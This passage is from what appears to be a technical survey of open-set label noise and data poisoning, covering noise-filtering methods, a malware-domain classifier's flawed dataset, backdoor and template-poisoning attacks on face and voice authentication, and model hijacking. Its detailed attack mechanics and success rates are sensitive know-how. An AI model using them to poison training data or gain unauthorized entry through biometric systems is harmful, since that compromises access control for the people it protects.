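In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 training images with outside images and left the labels as they were. An outside picture that took the place of an aeroplane was thus labelled "aeroplane". The replacements came from three other collections: CIFAR-100 and a shrunken version of ImageNet, which both cover many kinds of object, and SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers. The researchers left out any class that CIFAR-10 also has. They then trained a small network and measured its accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test images:

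| Source of the outside images | Ordinary training | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9% | 79.3% |
| ImageNet, shrunken | 58.6% | 79.4% |
| SVHN | 56.4% | 77.7% |

The same network reached 84.9% on the original data. Some of the loss must come from having only 30,000 good images instead of 50,000. Training a network on those 30,000 alone would show how much.

A larger experiment gave a similar result. It used 200 ImageNet classes, with 20% of the images in each class drawn at random from the other 800 classes. A ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, reached 58.5% accuracy with ordinary training and 70.3% with the new method.

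These figures suggest that accidental outsiders do visible damage, which would be good news for anyone trying to notice them. Later results are less reassuring. Sachdeva, Cordeiro and colleagues (2020), in *EvidentialMix*, mixed the two kinds of mislabelling in varying proportions and compared four methods for training on noisy labels. They wrote their own version of Wang and colleagues' method, since its code was not public, and used a larger network. With 60% of the CIFAR-10 training set mislabelled and the outside images drawn from ImageNet, the accuracies at the end of training were:

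| Method | All noise open-set | Half of each | All noise closed-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' method, rewritten | 85.5% | 58.9% | 46.5% |
| RoG | 85.9% | 70.3% | 59.8% |
| DivideMix | 92.5% | 92.8% | 94.6% |
| EvidentialMix | 90.9% | 93.4% | 94.1% |

In the first column, 30,000 of the 50,000 training images show none of the ten classes, yet every method scores above 85%. An engineer who saw 92.5% would have little reason to suspect that most of the training set was out of domain. The first two methods lose far more accuracy with closed-set noise, because the wrong labels on some images of a class conflict with the right labels on others. DivideMix and EvidentialMix do slightly better on pure closed-set noise because they can relabel those images and learn from them.

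In Wang and colleagues' own tests, ordinary training reached 62.4% accuracy with 40% closed-set noise, about the same as with open-set noise from CIFAR-100. The drop in accuracy from outside images therefore seems to depend heavily on the network and how it is trained, so it is an unreliable sign that such images are present.

These results may also not apply to latent classes. Sachdeva and colleagues gave each outside image a random label, and Wang and colleagues' ImageNet experiment mixed in images of 800 classes at random, so a fish was about as likely to end up under one label as another. These experiments hardly test the case of the cartoon character, where all the pictures of one undeclared class get the same label.

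### Finding the outliers within a class

Wang and colleagues' method estimates how likely each image is to be mislabelled and reduces its influence on training accordingly. They did not want to discard suspicious images, because some would be unusual but correctly labelled.

The estimate relies on the features the network computes just before its class scores. Images of the same kind should have similar features, so a cat in the "dog" folder should lie some way from most of the dogs. For each image $x$, the method finds the $k$ nearest neighbours with the same label and computes a local density:

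$$\mathrm{lrd}(x) = \frac{1}{\text{average reachability distance from } x \text{ to its } k \text{ neighbours}}$$

The reachability distance to a neighbour is the ordinary distance, except that it never falls below the distance from that neighbour to its own $k$-th nearest neighbour. This keeps a few very close pairs from distorting the result. The local outlier factor then compares the density around $x$ with the density around its neighbours:

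$$\mathrm{LOF}(x) = \text{average of } \frac{\mathrm{lrd}(x_j)}{\mathrm{lrd}(x)} \text{ over the neighbours } x_j$$

If a typical dog is at an average distance of 2 from its neighbours, its density is 0.5. A cat at an average distance of 6 has a density of about 0.17. If all the cat's neighbours are typical dogs, its outlier factor is 3, compared with about 1 for a typical dog.

The method repeats this calculation every ten passes through the training data, adds up the scores from all rounds so far, and converts the total to a number $s$ between 0 and 1. An image with $s$ above 0.5 counts as noisy, and its loss gets the weight $1 - s$. The others keep a weight of 1. The main part of the training loss becomes

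$$-\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{\text{clean}} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) + \sum_{\text{noisy}} (1 - s_j)\log p_{y_j}(x_j)\right)$$

A cat image with a score of 0.9 therefore still trains the network to predict "dog", but with a tenth of the normal weight. A second term in the loss pushes the features of noisy images away from those of clean ones, which makes the outliers easier to find in the next round.

Wang and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the images replaced from CIFAR-100. The full method reached 79.3% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 76.0% when they gave the noisy images no weight, and to 74.5% when they gave them full weight. Looking for outliers only once, at the start, gave 70.3%. Removing the noisy images completely lowers accuracy because the detector also catches good images near the border between two classes, which are often informative.

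That is a sensible compromise for accuracy, but it has a security drawback because the method deliberately lets images that probably belong to no declared class have some influence on training.

Whether an image counts as an outlier also depends on $k$, the number of nearest neighbours considered, which Wang and colleagues set to half the number of images in the class. In the latent-class experiment on CIFAR-10, a "dog" class poisoned with cats would contain 5,000 of each, so $k$ would be 5,000. If the network keeps the two animals in separate clusters, a cat's nearest neighbours are the other 4,999 cats and one dog. The cats are then about as densely clustered as the dogs, so neither group stands out.

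With 500 cats among 5,000 dogs, $k$ is 2,750. At least 2,251 of each cat's neighbours must be dogs, which lie further away, so the cats should get high scores. Judging by the formula, the method could find a small latent class but miss one as large as the target class, though Wang and colleagues didn't test either case.

### Filters that look for disagreement

Other filters compare what the network predicts with what the label says. Sachdeva and colleagues train two networks side by side. One of them produces an amount of evidence for each class, never less than zero, and adds 1 to get a value $\alpha_c$. With $S$ as the sum of these values, and $y_c$ equal to 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest, the loss for one image is

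$$\sum_c \left[\left(y_c - \frac{\alpha_c}{S}\right)^2 + \frac{\alpha_c(S - \alpha_c)}{S^2(S+1)}\right]$$

If the network has ten classes, with 90 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, the loss is about 0.01 when that class matches the label and about 1.8 when it does not. If the network has no evidence for any class, the loss is about 0.98.

EvidentialMix uses these three levels to sort the training set, treating low-loss images as clean, high-loss images as closed-set noise, and those in between as open-set noise. The second network trains on the clean and closed-set groups and ignores the open-set group for that pass. It then provides improved labels for training the first network.

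The filter in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module* (2025) also splits samples three ways. It measures the disagreement between the network's prediction and a sample's label with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between two probability distributions that runs from 0 to 1 when computed with base-2 logarithms. A sample counts as clean if 1 minus this divergence is above a threshold, or if the network is confident enough in its label. The method divides the remaining samples into closed-set noise, which it relabels, and open-set noise, which it discards. The paper reports that the method outperformed many earlier ones on four datasets, including Food101N.

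Suppose the stable-yard network gives a cat labelled "dog" probabilities of 5% for "dog", 50% for "horse" and 45% for "sheep". Its clean score is about 0.15, so the filter would probably send it for further inspection. But if the network has already learned to call cats dogs, it may give the picture 97% for "dog", 2% for "horse" and 1% for "sheep". The score is then about 0.985, higher than many pictures of real dogs would get.

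Filters of this type therefore work best when the outside images have scattered labels, because the network cannot learn a consistent rule for them. If every cat is labeled "dog", the network soon predicts "dog" as well, so the filter has a chance of catching the cats only early in training, before the network has learned the wrong rule. That period may be short if cats already look more like dogs than like horses or sheep.

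### Outside images that raise accuracy

Some researchers question whether outside images need filtering at all. Wei, Tao and colleagues state their finding in the title of their 2021 paper, *Open-set label noise can improve robustness against inherent label noise*. In *Partial-label Learning with Mixed Closed-set and Open-set Out-of-candidate Examples*, He, Feng and Yang (2023) call such a result counter-intuitive and say it led them to reconsider outside images.

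In some datasets, annotators may give several possible labels for one picture. If "tiger" is not on the list of labels, an annotator might mark a tiger as "cat or retriever". One method first tries to identify such pictures, then keeps them in training but repeatedly assigns each one a random label from those the annotator marked.

The average slope at the start of this section shows why the random labels matter. A tiger whose label keeps changing between "cat" and "retriever" pushes the network towards 50% for each, while a fixed label of "cat" pushes it towards 100% for "cat". Changing the labels of an outside image therefore trains the network to spread its probability across classes, which makes the image easier to catch with a threshold on the top probability. This technique does not show that fixed wrong labels are safe.

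Wan and colleagues came closer to that second idea. They trained networks on 80% of the classes in several datasets and recorded how the networks labeled images from the remaining classes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained without dogs classified nearly all of them as cats. On handwritten digits, networks mostly labeled 7s as 2s but gave 3s several different labels. Like the results in the previous section, these are baselines for unpoisoned models.

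Wan and colleagues then took outside images that a network had scored highly for a declared class, added them to the training set under that class, and trained again. Accuracy on the declared classes rose, more on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the extra images give the network a broader representation of each class.

A latent-class attacker would also label dogs as "cat". That attack lowered clean accuracy slightly on average, but most of its class pairs were dissimilar, whereas Wan and colleagues added only images that the network already assigned to a class with high confidence. Their result means that an undeclared class in the training data does not have to lower accuracy.

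Their full method, CECL, builds on this. It computes an average feature vector for each declared class and adds a doubtful image to a class if the image's features are close enough to that average. It uses the more distant images as negative examples to push the declared classes apart. On a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 undeclared classes, CECL scored 77.2% in the test with the least noise, compared with 75.9% without the distant images.

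All these gains are in accuracy on declared classes, and they do not show which labels new images from the undeclared classes receive after contaminated training. Wan and colleagues' counts come from networks trained without the outside images. Wang and colleagues measured how precisely their method flagged bad training images, but they tested the networks only on declared classes. They also replaced the final layer of the network trained on Google's search results with one trained on CIFAR-100. This measured how useful the network's features were, but it removed the layer that would have labelled the cartoon character "jasmine".

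Sachdeva and colleagues offer some indirect evidence in two-dimensional plots of their training images' features. The outside images were spread among the clusters of the ten declared classes with DivideMix and the rewritten version of Wang and colleagues' method, but formed their own cluster with EvidentialMix. The plots show training images rather than new ones, and the network has only ten labels, so it must still assign one of them to each image in a separate cluster.

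### Classes that the records cannot separate

A person who looks through the "dog" folder can spot a cat, but sometimes the data do not contain enough information for anyone to notice the undeclared class. Zhang, Zhao and Zhou (2020) study this case in *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns*.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that helps community health centres diagnose patients with a cough and shortness of breath. Most of these patients have asthma or pneumonia, but a few have lung cancer. Diagnosing the cancer requires a CT scanner, which the centres cannot afford, so their records list the cancer patients under asthma or pneumonia. A model trained on the records therefore has no lung cancer class. Rereading the records would not identify the cancer patients, because what distinguishes them was never recorded. Zhang and colleagues also mention an aircraft detector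 whose operators had labelled the signals of a new type of aircraft as older types.

Their remedy starts with a model that may refuse to answer. A wrong answer costs 1 and a refusal costs $\theta$, a number between 0 and 0.5. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering costs $1 - p$ on average, so refusing is cheaper when

$$p < 1 - \theta$$

With $\theta$ at 0.3, the model refuses whenever its top probability is below 70%. If the centres recorded half of their cancer patients as asthma and half as pneumonia, a good model gives a new cancer patient about a 50% probability of each, so it refuses.

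A refusal may also mean that an ordinary asthma case is hard to tell from pneumonia. To separate the two explanations, the method tries extra measurements from a list, such as the CT scan, on some of the patients, within a set budget. It trains a new model with each measurement and selects the measurement that gives the lowest combined penalty for errors and refusals.

The method drops the worse half of the candidates after each round, because dividing the budget equally would use much of it on useless measurements. With eight candidates and a budget of 2,400 measurements, it takes 800 in each of three rounds, which is 100 per candidate in the first, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. The winner ends up with 700 measurements instead of the 300 it would get from an equal split, so the final model has more data to learn from.

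The two models then work in a cascade. The first keeps the patients it classifies with high confidence and passes the rest to the second, which also uses the new measurement. Patients that the second model also classifies with low confidence become candidates for an undeclared class, and a person has to decide whether they form one.

Zhang and colleagues tried this on 2,000 handwritten digits described by six different sets of measurements. They started with one set, hid some of the digits under the labels of others, and let the method choose among the remaining five sets. The test included the hidden digits, which the model was supposed to recognise as unknown. With the largest budget, three of the results were:

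| Measurements available at first | Ordinary model with refusals | With an extra set and the cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Profile correlations | 93.4% | 92.5% |
| Fourier coefficients | 68.7% | 89.4% |
| Morphological features | 57.5% | 87.0% |

The extra measurements helped a lot when the first set was poor, but not when it was good. The scores combine the declared and hidden digits, so part of the gain may come from telling the declared ones apart more accurately. But the test does include the undeclared class, unlike the accuracy tests of the noise filters.

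The method assumes that the model's confident answers are correct. In another experiment, with body sensors, the researchers labelled joggers "walking" or "running" at random, which keeps the model's confidence in either label low. If they had labelled every jogger "running", the model could have become confident and never passed the joggers on. The same could happen if the health centres recorded every cancer patient as asthmatic. The method therefore depends on scattered labels too, and it can miss an undeclared class that always gets the same label. Zhang and colleagues leave confident errors to future work.

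### Invalid names in a malware detector

Most of these experiments built the contamination into the data. A dataset for detecting malware contained it from the start.

Malware on an infected computer needs to contact the server that controls it. Defenders could block a single fixed internet name, so many malware programs use a domain generation algorithm, which produces many random-looking names. The attacker registers one, and the malware tries the names in turn until one works. Since most of the names do not exist, the infected computer leaves a trail of failed lookups.

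*False Sense of Security* (Drichel and Meyer, 2023) examines classifiers that try to tell these names from harmless ones. The malicious examples came from DGArchive, a collection of names sorted by the algorithm that produced them. The benign examples came from a month of failed lookups on the network of RWTH Aachen University, about 35 million different names, from which the researchers removed any that were in DGArchive. "Benign" is thus another label that comes from the source, since it meant that somebody on the network had looked the name up and that it was not on a list of known malicious names.

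Drichel and Meyer found that 7.64% of the benign names in the training set were invalid. Some lacked an ending such as ".com" or had one that does not exist. None of the malicious names were invalid, because malware cannot reach a server through an invalid name. The invalid names could be counted exactly because internet names have formal rules for validity, while there is no comparable rule for deciding whether a picture shows a dog.

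Whether the invalid names are out of domain depends on what the classifier's makers declared. If "benign" means "not produced by malware", the names belong to that class. If the classifier is supposed to sort valid internet names, they are outside its domain, and labelling them "benign" is open-set mislabelling. Drichel and Meyer accept that a detection system can treat invalid names as benign, but object to using them to train and test the classifier.

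A classifier can learn from these examples that an invalid name is always benign. An attacker gains nothing from that rule, since an invalid name can't be used to contact a server. But the researchers warn that the classifier may rely on the easy rule instead of learning subtler differences between valid names, and that the easy cases inflate its test results.

Their figures bound the second effect. The original classifier raised a false alarm on 0.255% of benign names. If 7.64% of the benign test names were also invalid and it classified all of them correctly, its false-alarm rate on valid names was 0.255% divided by 0.9236, or about 0.276%. The invalid names in the test set therefore improved the reported rate only slightly.

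When Drichel and Meyer trained and tested the classifier on a different selection of names, the false-alarm rate rose to 4.24%, and accuracy fell from 99.86% to 96.92%. The new selection excluded invalid names and included only one name for each registered domain. In the original data, a classifier could learn that anything ending in the university's own domain was benign, and the test contained many similar names. Because the experiment does not separate the effects of the two corrections, it does not measure the harm from training on invalid names.

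The researchers did find an exploitable weakness elsewhere in the same data. The training set had 3,382 benign names that began with "www." and only 183 malicious ones. When the researchers added "www." to malicious names that the classifiers had caught, 74% of those names escaped detection. Names beginning with "www." are valid and inside the declared domain, so they are not a latent class. But the result shows that a pattern in under 1% of the benign examples can strongly influence a classifier, provided it is rare in the other class.

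Drichel and Meyer recommend a simple check before the classifier to keep invalid names out of both training and use. They tested a classifier with this check on recorded traffic from the company Siemens, about 17 months newer than the training data. To remove the other weaknesses, they gave the classifier only the registered part of each name. It detected 86% of the malicious names on average and raised false alarms on 0.5% of the benign ones. The test included about 311 million benign names, so this rate produced more than 1.5 million false alarms, and the researchers therefore advise against acting on the classification of a single name.

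## A stranger's face learned as an authorised person

An access-control system has to act on a single classification whenever somebody stands at the door, unlike Drichel and Meyer's malware detector. Its declared domain is a list of people, such as the staff of an office, and everybody else is outside the domain. Enrolment adds a person to the list. The system takes one or more pictures and stores them, or data computed from them, under a name. Anyone who can influence this step, or the training data behind it, may be able to file a stranger's pictures under an authorised name.

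### Labels and templates

The simplest design is a classifier with one label per person. In an office with 200 employees, the classifier gives a visitor one of the 200 names unless the system rejects the picture. Adding a 201st employee requires a new label and retraining the network.

That is impractical for most biometric systems. Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, point out that the builders often cannot know at training time who the users will be. They therefore train a network on a large collection of other people's faces and use it to compute an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for two pictures of the same person. At enrolment, the system stores the embeddings of the new user's pictures as a template. It later accepts a picture $x$ as person $i$ if its embedding $f(x)$ is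 close enough to that person's template $t_i$:

$$\lVert f(x) - t_i \rVert < \tau$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the largest distance the system accepts as a match. A visitor's picture can be farther than $\tau$ from every enrolled person, so the system can return "none of these", as it can with Duin and Pekalska's regions. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) distinguishes identification, which compares a face with a whole database of people, from verification, which compares it with one person's stored images, as a phone does to recognise its owner.

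A template system involves two lists of people, those in the network's training data and those enrolled. Only the enrolled people are its declared domain, and that list can change daily without retraining. But according to Unnervik and colleagues, most published work on backdoors in face recognition used classifiers with one label per person.

### Five copies of one photograph

Chen, Liu and colleagues ran an early and much-cited experiment of that kind in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017). They trained DeepID, a nine-layer network, on about 600,000 face images from YouTube videos, each labelled as one of 1,283 people. They kept ten images of each person for testing, and a network trained on clean data labelled 97.83% of the test images correctly.

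For one attack, the researchers picked a single face photograph, which they call the key, and a random target label. They made five copies of the photograph and changed every pixel value in each copy by a random amount of at most 5, on a scale from 0 to 255. The poison consisted only of these five copies, each given the target label. After training, they tested the network on the key itself and 20 new noisy copies. An input counted as a success only if the network gave the target label a probability above 85%.

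All ten runs of the experiment had a success rate of 100%. Clean accuracy was between 97.50% and 97.85%, so the largest drop was equivalent to about 42 of the 12,830 test images. In a control test using noisy copies of a different photograph, none received the target label, even without the 85% requirement, so the poisoned networks had not simply become more likely to output that name.

The attack also worked on VGG-Face, a 38-layer network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million pictures of celebrities. Chen and colleagues kept the first 37 layers fixed and trained only the last one on their poisoned dataset. Five samples again gave 100% success, so the attack worked without changing how the network represents faces.

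### Whose face it was

The key photograph came from the same YouTube collection as the training data, and the researchers checked only that its true label differed from the target label. The person in it therefore very probably had many correctly labelled pictures in the training set, which makes this closed-set mislabelling rather than the mislabelling of a stranger.

Chen and colleagues do not report how the poisoned networks labelled other photographs of that person. Readers cannot infer this from clean accuracy, because each person has only ten test images. If all ten had received the target label, accuracy would have fallen by 0.08 percentage points, well within the variation between runs.

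Their physical test came closer to the case of a stranger, because it used five friends who were presumably not in the YouTube collection. The researchers photographed each friend from five angles in a pair of sunglasses and again in a pair of reading glasses, which gave 50 pictures. With any one of these pictures as the key, five poisoned samples again gave 100% success. But the researchers seem to have tested the network on the same photograph with slight noise, as before. At a real door, a new picture of the friend would differ from the key in pose, light and expression, so this result does not show that the system would have let the friend in.

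A second test did use new pictures, with the glasses as a trigger. For each friend in turn, the researchers poisoned the training data with the 20 pictures of the other four wearing one of the pairs, plus up to 180 faces from the dataset with the same glasses pasted on digitally. They tested the network on the five pictures of the remaining friend, whose face was not in the training data. With the sunglasses, two of the five friends received the target label in every picture with 40 poisoned samples, but the other three did not reach 100% even with 200. The reading glasses worked less well, though with 80 samples at least one of each friend's five pictures succeeded. A stranger wearing the right accessory could therefore pass as an authorised person some of the time, but five pictures per person are too few for a precise rate.

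### Why so few samples were enough

The poisoning rate in the single-photograph attack was

$$\frac{5}{600{,}000} \approx 0.0008\%$$

This is about 13,000 times lower than the 11.1% in the latent-class experiment on CIFAR-10. Part of the difference comes from the number of classes. With 1,283 labels, the average person has about 468 images, so five poisoned copies make up roughly 1% of an average target class, while the cats in the CIFAR-10 experiment made up half of their target class.

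The poisoned copies also appeared many times during training. Chen and colleagues balanced the training data by drawing 90 images per label in each pass. For an average target label, about one of the 90 was a poisoned copy, so such copies appeared roughly 430 times over the 450 passes. If the target person had only 100 images, they appeared about four times as often.

The attack was also easy because the network had little to learn. Two noisy copies of the key typically differ by about 4 levels per pixel value, so the training and test copies are nearly identical. The network only has to return the target label in a very small region of the input space, much smaller than the region covered by a class as varied as cats.

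The other attacks in the same study fit this explanation. They used patterns that had to work on any face, and they needed more poison. These are some of the results for DeepID:

| What should produce the target label | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One photograph, with slight noise | 5 | 100% |
| Any face with medium-sized purple sunglasses pasted on | 57 | about 90% |
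| Any face with a cartoon image faintly blended in | 115 | 83.0% |
| Any face with a random pattern blended in | 115 | 97.4% |
| Any face with large black-framed glasses, which were faint in the training images | 57 | 7.3% |

The researchers tried only certain sample counts, so the rows do not show the minimum each pattern needs. The rows also show that factors other than variety matter. The purple sunglasses worked with far fewer samples than the black frames when both were faint in training, possibly because the sunglasses cover more of the face. With 577 samples, every pair of glasses in that test succeeded more than 90% of the time.

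One stranger's face is more varied than one photograph but much less varied than a class such as cats, so an attacker would probably need more than five samples, but far fewer than 5,000, to make the system accept new pictures of a stranger. Chen and colleagues did not measure this number.

### An insider who can write labels

The attacker in this experiment knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data, and can only add a few labelled images. Chen and colleagues argue that a single member of the team that collects the pictures could do this, for instance at a company that uses face recognition instead of badges.

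Such an insider could more easily enrol the stranger under the stranger's own name, but an auditor who compared the list of authorised people with the payroll would find the extra name. If the insider instead files the stranger's pictures under an existing employee's name, the list doesn't change, and the entry log will show only that the employee came in.

Chen and colleagues tried two simple checks for poisoned images. Counting the images per label did not help, because the counts were already very uneven. They also averaged all the training images and removed the 5% furthest from the average, none of which were poisoned. An ordinary photograph of the wrong person looks no more unusual than one of the right person. Someone who looked through the employee's folder would have a better chance of finding the poisoned images, since five nearly identical pictures of a different face are conspicuous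 among a few hundred.

Other researchers doubt that attackers can reach the training data. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls such attacks "far from feasible" because attackers often do not know which system they face and cannot alter the data behind a network that somebody else has already trained. It favours attacks that only require an altered or averaged face in the enrolment database. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a greater risk for voice systems, because their builders increasingly take recordings from cloud services and the web and may include poisoned ones without knowing it. An outsider might therefore be able to poison a public collection but have trouble aiming the attack at a particular office, while both are easier for an insider.

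### From training labels to enrolled users

Poisoned training labels are less effective against a template system, because the person the attacker wants to impersonate may not appear in the training data. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025) measured this for voices, with clicking sounds as triggers. When the system had one label per speaker, the attack succeeded up to 97.49% of the time. Against a template system, it succeeded over 90% of the time only if the enrolled speaker sounded very similar to someone in the training data, with a cosine similarity above 0.80. (Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for those at right angles.) For most enrolled speakers, the closest match was between 0.50 and 0.70, and the attack succeeded much less often.

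An attacker who can put both people in the training data does better. Unnervik and colleagues trained face networks so that adding a checkerboard pattern to one person's picture moves its embedding close to another person's. In their illustration, the pattern reduces the distance between two men's embeddings from 1.32 to 0.19, and the system accepts anything below 0.25 as a match. The large pattern worked 98.7% of the time on average, while a small square averaged 39.4% and varied widely between networks.

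### Two voices in one account

An attacker who can interfere with enrolment can succeed without tampering with the network. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, examined how people register their voices with Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri. Alexa asked for four spoken queries and Siri for three, and neither retrained its network during registration. They then built their own test systems, which average the feature vectors of a user's recordings to make that user's template. For each victim, they replaced half of the registration recordings with another speaker's.

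A short calculation shows why such a template can accept both people. Suppose all the victim's recordings give the same vector $v$ and all the attacker's give $a$, both of length 1, with cosine similarity $c$. The template is then $(v + a)/2$, and its cosine similarity to either voice is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + c}{2}}$$

If the voices are unrelated and $c$ is 0, each has a similarity of 0.71 to the template. With a clean template, the victim's similarity would be 1 and the attacker's 0. Real recordings of one person vary, so the acceptance threshold cannot be close to 1. A threshold of 0.6, for example, would admit both speakers.

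Li and colleagues tested two voice networks, Deep Speaker and a network from the Visual Geometry Group (VGG) at Oxford. They also trained poisoned versions in which the attacker's voice appeared under the labels of 5% or 10% of the training accounts. The attackers got into this share of the victims' accounts:

| Network and test recordings | Clean network | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
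| Deep Speaker, LibriSpeech | 88.0% | 89.5% | 93.2% |
| Deep Speaker, VoxCeleb | 93.7% | 95.3% | not reported |
| VGG, VoxCeleb | 99.7% | 99.5% | not reported |
| VGG, LibriSpeech | 88.5% | 88.0% | 79.5% |

The researchers say that poisoning the network makes the attack slightly more successful. It did for Deep Speaker, but it made the attack on the VGG network less successful, by nine percentage points in one case. The false recordings at registration account for nearly all of the attack's effect. Poisoning the training data reduced overall recognition accuracy by at most 0.8 percentage points.

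The attacker's recordings are normal speech filed under the wrong name and contain no hidden signal. Li and colleagues found that simple statistics on the recordings and their feature vectors did not separate mixed accounts from ordinary ones. They trained another network to examine pairs of vectors from the same account, and report that it detects about 95% of the attacked accounts.

Mohammadi, Sood and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Backdoor Triggered and Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks in Voice Authentication Systems*, tried a less extensive version. They changed only 5% of the accounts, replacing half of the ten recordings in each with speech from people kept out of the dataset. Those speakers had no accounts of their own, so this is open-set mislabelling. The detector found 93% to 95% of the altered accounts. However, of the accounts it flagged as altered in this way, 24% in one collection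 of recordings and 32% in a separate one had not been. They did not report how often the outside speakers could log in.

### A template that labels its own data

Some systems can learn a stranger's face as the owner's without anyone mislabelling a picture. Faces change with age, beards and glasses, so a system may add recently accepted pictures to the owner's template. It then labels its own new data by treating every picture it accepts as an example of the owner.

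*Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012) proposes measuring the share of impostor samples that a system adds to its template, and warns that a template containing such samples matches impostors more easily.

Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019), in *Biometric Backdoors*, turned this feedback into an attack. The attacker wears coloured glasses that shift the embedding of their face towards the owner's. The system accepts a picture of the attacker in the glasses and adds it to the template, which extends the accepted region a little towards the attacker's own face. After several updates, the system accepts the attacker without glasses and still accepts the owner. The first accepted picture already unlocks the device, so the attacker changes the template to gain permanent access without a disguise.

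How fast this works depends on how the system compares a new picture with the template. One rule measures the distance to the average of the stored embeddings, $c$. If the template contains $n$ pictures and the system adds one with embedding $z$, the new average is

$$c' = c + \frac{z - c}{n + 1}$$

An accepted picture is at most $\tau$ from $c$, so adding it moves the average by at most $\tau/(n+1)$. The experiments began with ten pictures per owner, so ten updates can move the average by at most $(1/11 + 1/12 + \dots + 1/20)\tau$, or about $0.67\tau$. The accepted region therefore reaches at most about $1.67\tau$ from the starting average.

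For one of the networks, ResNet-50, $\tau$ was 0.923, so the reach is about 1.01 after one update, 1.15 after three and 1.54 after ten. Its embeddings have length 1, and two such vectors at right angles are 1.41 apart. Ten updates can therefore reach even an unrelated face, but three usually cannot.

Another rule measures the distance to the nearest stored picture. A single new picture at the edge of the accepted region then extends it by as much as $\tau$, so the attack should be faster. Lovisotto and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of attacker and owner and counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's pictures without glasses. The table gives the success rates after one, three and ten injected pictures:

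| Network | Distance to the average | Distance to the nearest picture |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 1%, 9%, 77% | 40%, 93%, 95% |
| VGG16 | 4%, 19%, 85% | 61%, 98%, 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 2%, 20%, 97% | 38%, 95%, 96% |

They also tried a third rule and versions that give recent pictures more weight. Across all combinations, 71% to 100% of attacks had succeeded by the tenth injection. They summarise this as attackers succeeding in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts.

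These results are for a white-box attacker, who knows the network and the update rule but not the template, and has one picture of the owner. When the attacker had to design the glasses on a different network, success fell to around 15%, mostly because the target system never accepted a picture with the glasses.

The owner would have little reason to notice. The system rejected the owner and accepted uninvolved people at almost the same rates as before, because neither rate measures how it treats the attacker. A test of clean accuracy has the same gap. In earlier experiments by other researchers, the system discarded old pictures as it added new ones. After ten injections it rejected the owner more than 90% of the time. Most people would respond by enrolling again, which would remove the attacker.

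Lovisotto and colleagues added the glasses to the pictures digitally and did not attack any commercial device. Printed glasses in front of a real camera would give the attacker less control over the embedding. A system can also require proof of identity before it updates a user's template. They report that, at the time of the study, Windows Hello required a PIN or password before an update, whereas Apple's Face ID could update its template after an ordinary successful match.

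### Updates that keep the same direction

Lovisotto and colleagues also propose a way to detect the attack. The injected pictures have to lead towards the attacker's face, so they lie in roughly the same direction from the owner's average. For two consecutive updates $z_1$ and $z_2$, the system computes

$$\cos\theta = \frac{(c - z_1) \cdot (c - z_2)}{\lVert c - z_1 \rVert \, \lVert c - z_2 \rVert}$$

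and raises an alarm if the result is too close to 1.

Genuine updates can also keep moving in the same direction, for example when the owner grows a beard. The researchers compared the attacks with more than 1.1 million genuine updates and report equal error rates, measured at the threshold where the share of genuine pairs that raise an alarm equals the share of poisoned pairs that do not. Depending on the network, the rates were 4.0% to 7.6% for changes in age, pose and facial hair, 11.3% to 14.6% for owners wearing glasses or sunglasses, and 5.4% to 7.9% for all the changes together. FaceNet's rate for all the changes together was 7.7%, which means that about one genuine pair in 13 raises an alarm. The owner can still get in, but the template may stop adapting to changes such as a new pair of sunglasses.

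In simulated attacks on the rule that uses the average, the system with the check in place caught over 99% at the second injection and removed the added pictures. At that point, it accepted the attacker without glasses less than 6% of the time. With the nearest-picture rule, 38% to 61% of attacks succeed after one injection, before there is a second update to compare, so the check can only end access the attacker already has. An attacker who knew about the check might also take a less direct route, which would require more injections.

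### Attacks on working systems

Poisoning can also affect the programs that work with the recogniser. Many face recognition systems include a separate classifier meant to distinguish a live face from a spoof, such as a printed photograph. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) reports an attack that replaces part of this classifier's training data so that the classifier no longer detects certain spoofs. A picture of an authorised person may then open the door even if the recogniser's own list of people is correct.

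All of these experiments used research datasets, except Chen and colleagues' physical test, which used photographs of a few volunteers. It is uncertain whether anyone has used such a backdoor against a working system. Unnervik and colleagues wrote in 2024 that people could only speculate about this, because the methods for detecting backdoors were not thorough enough. They were referring to hidden behaviour in trained models, not to false recordings or pictures added at enrolment, which an investigator could find by looking at the account.

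## A second task hidden in someone else's classifier

The attackers of face and voice systems only wanted a stranger to be accepted as an authorised user. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2021), in *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models*, showed that a poisoner can teach a classifier a second task. Without the owner's knowledge, they made a network meant to recognise animals and vehicles read handwritten digits as well. They call this model hijacking.

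The attacker collects data for the second task, assigns each of its classes a different label from the owner's list, and secretly adds the samples to the training set. A latent-class attack does this with one undeclared class, while a hijacker does it with several, so the attacker can tell from the returned label which undeclared class an input belongs to.

### Reading a 7 from the word "horse"

Suppose the owner trains a classifier on CIFAR-10. Salem and colleagues pair the first class of the hidden task with the first label on the owner's list, the second with the second, and so on, whatever the labels mean. With CIFAR-10's labels in alphabetical order, the ten digits are paired like this:

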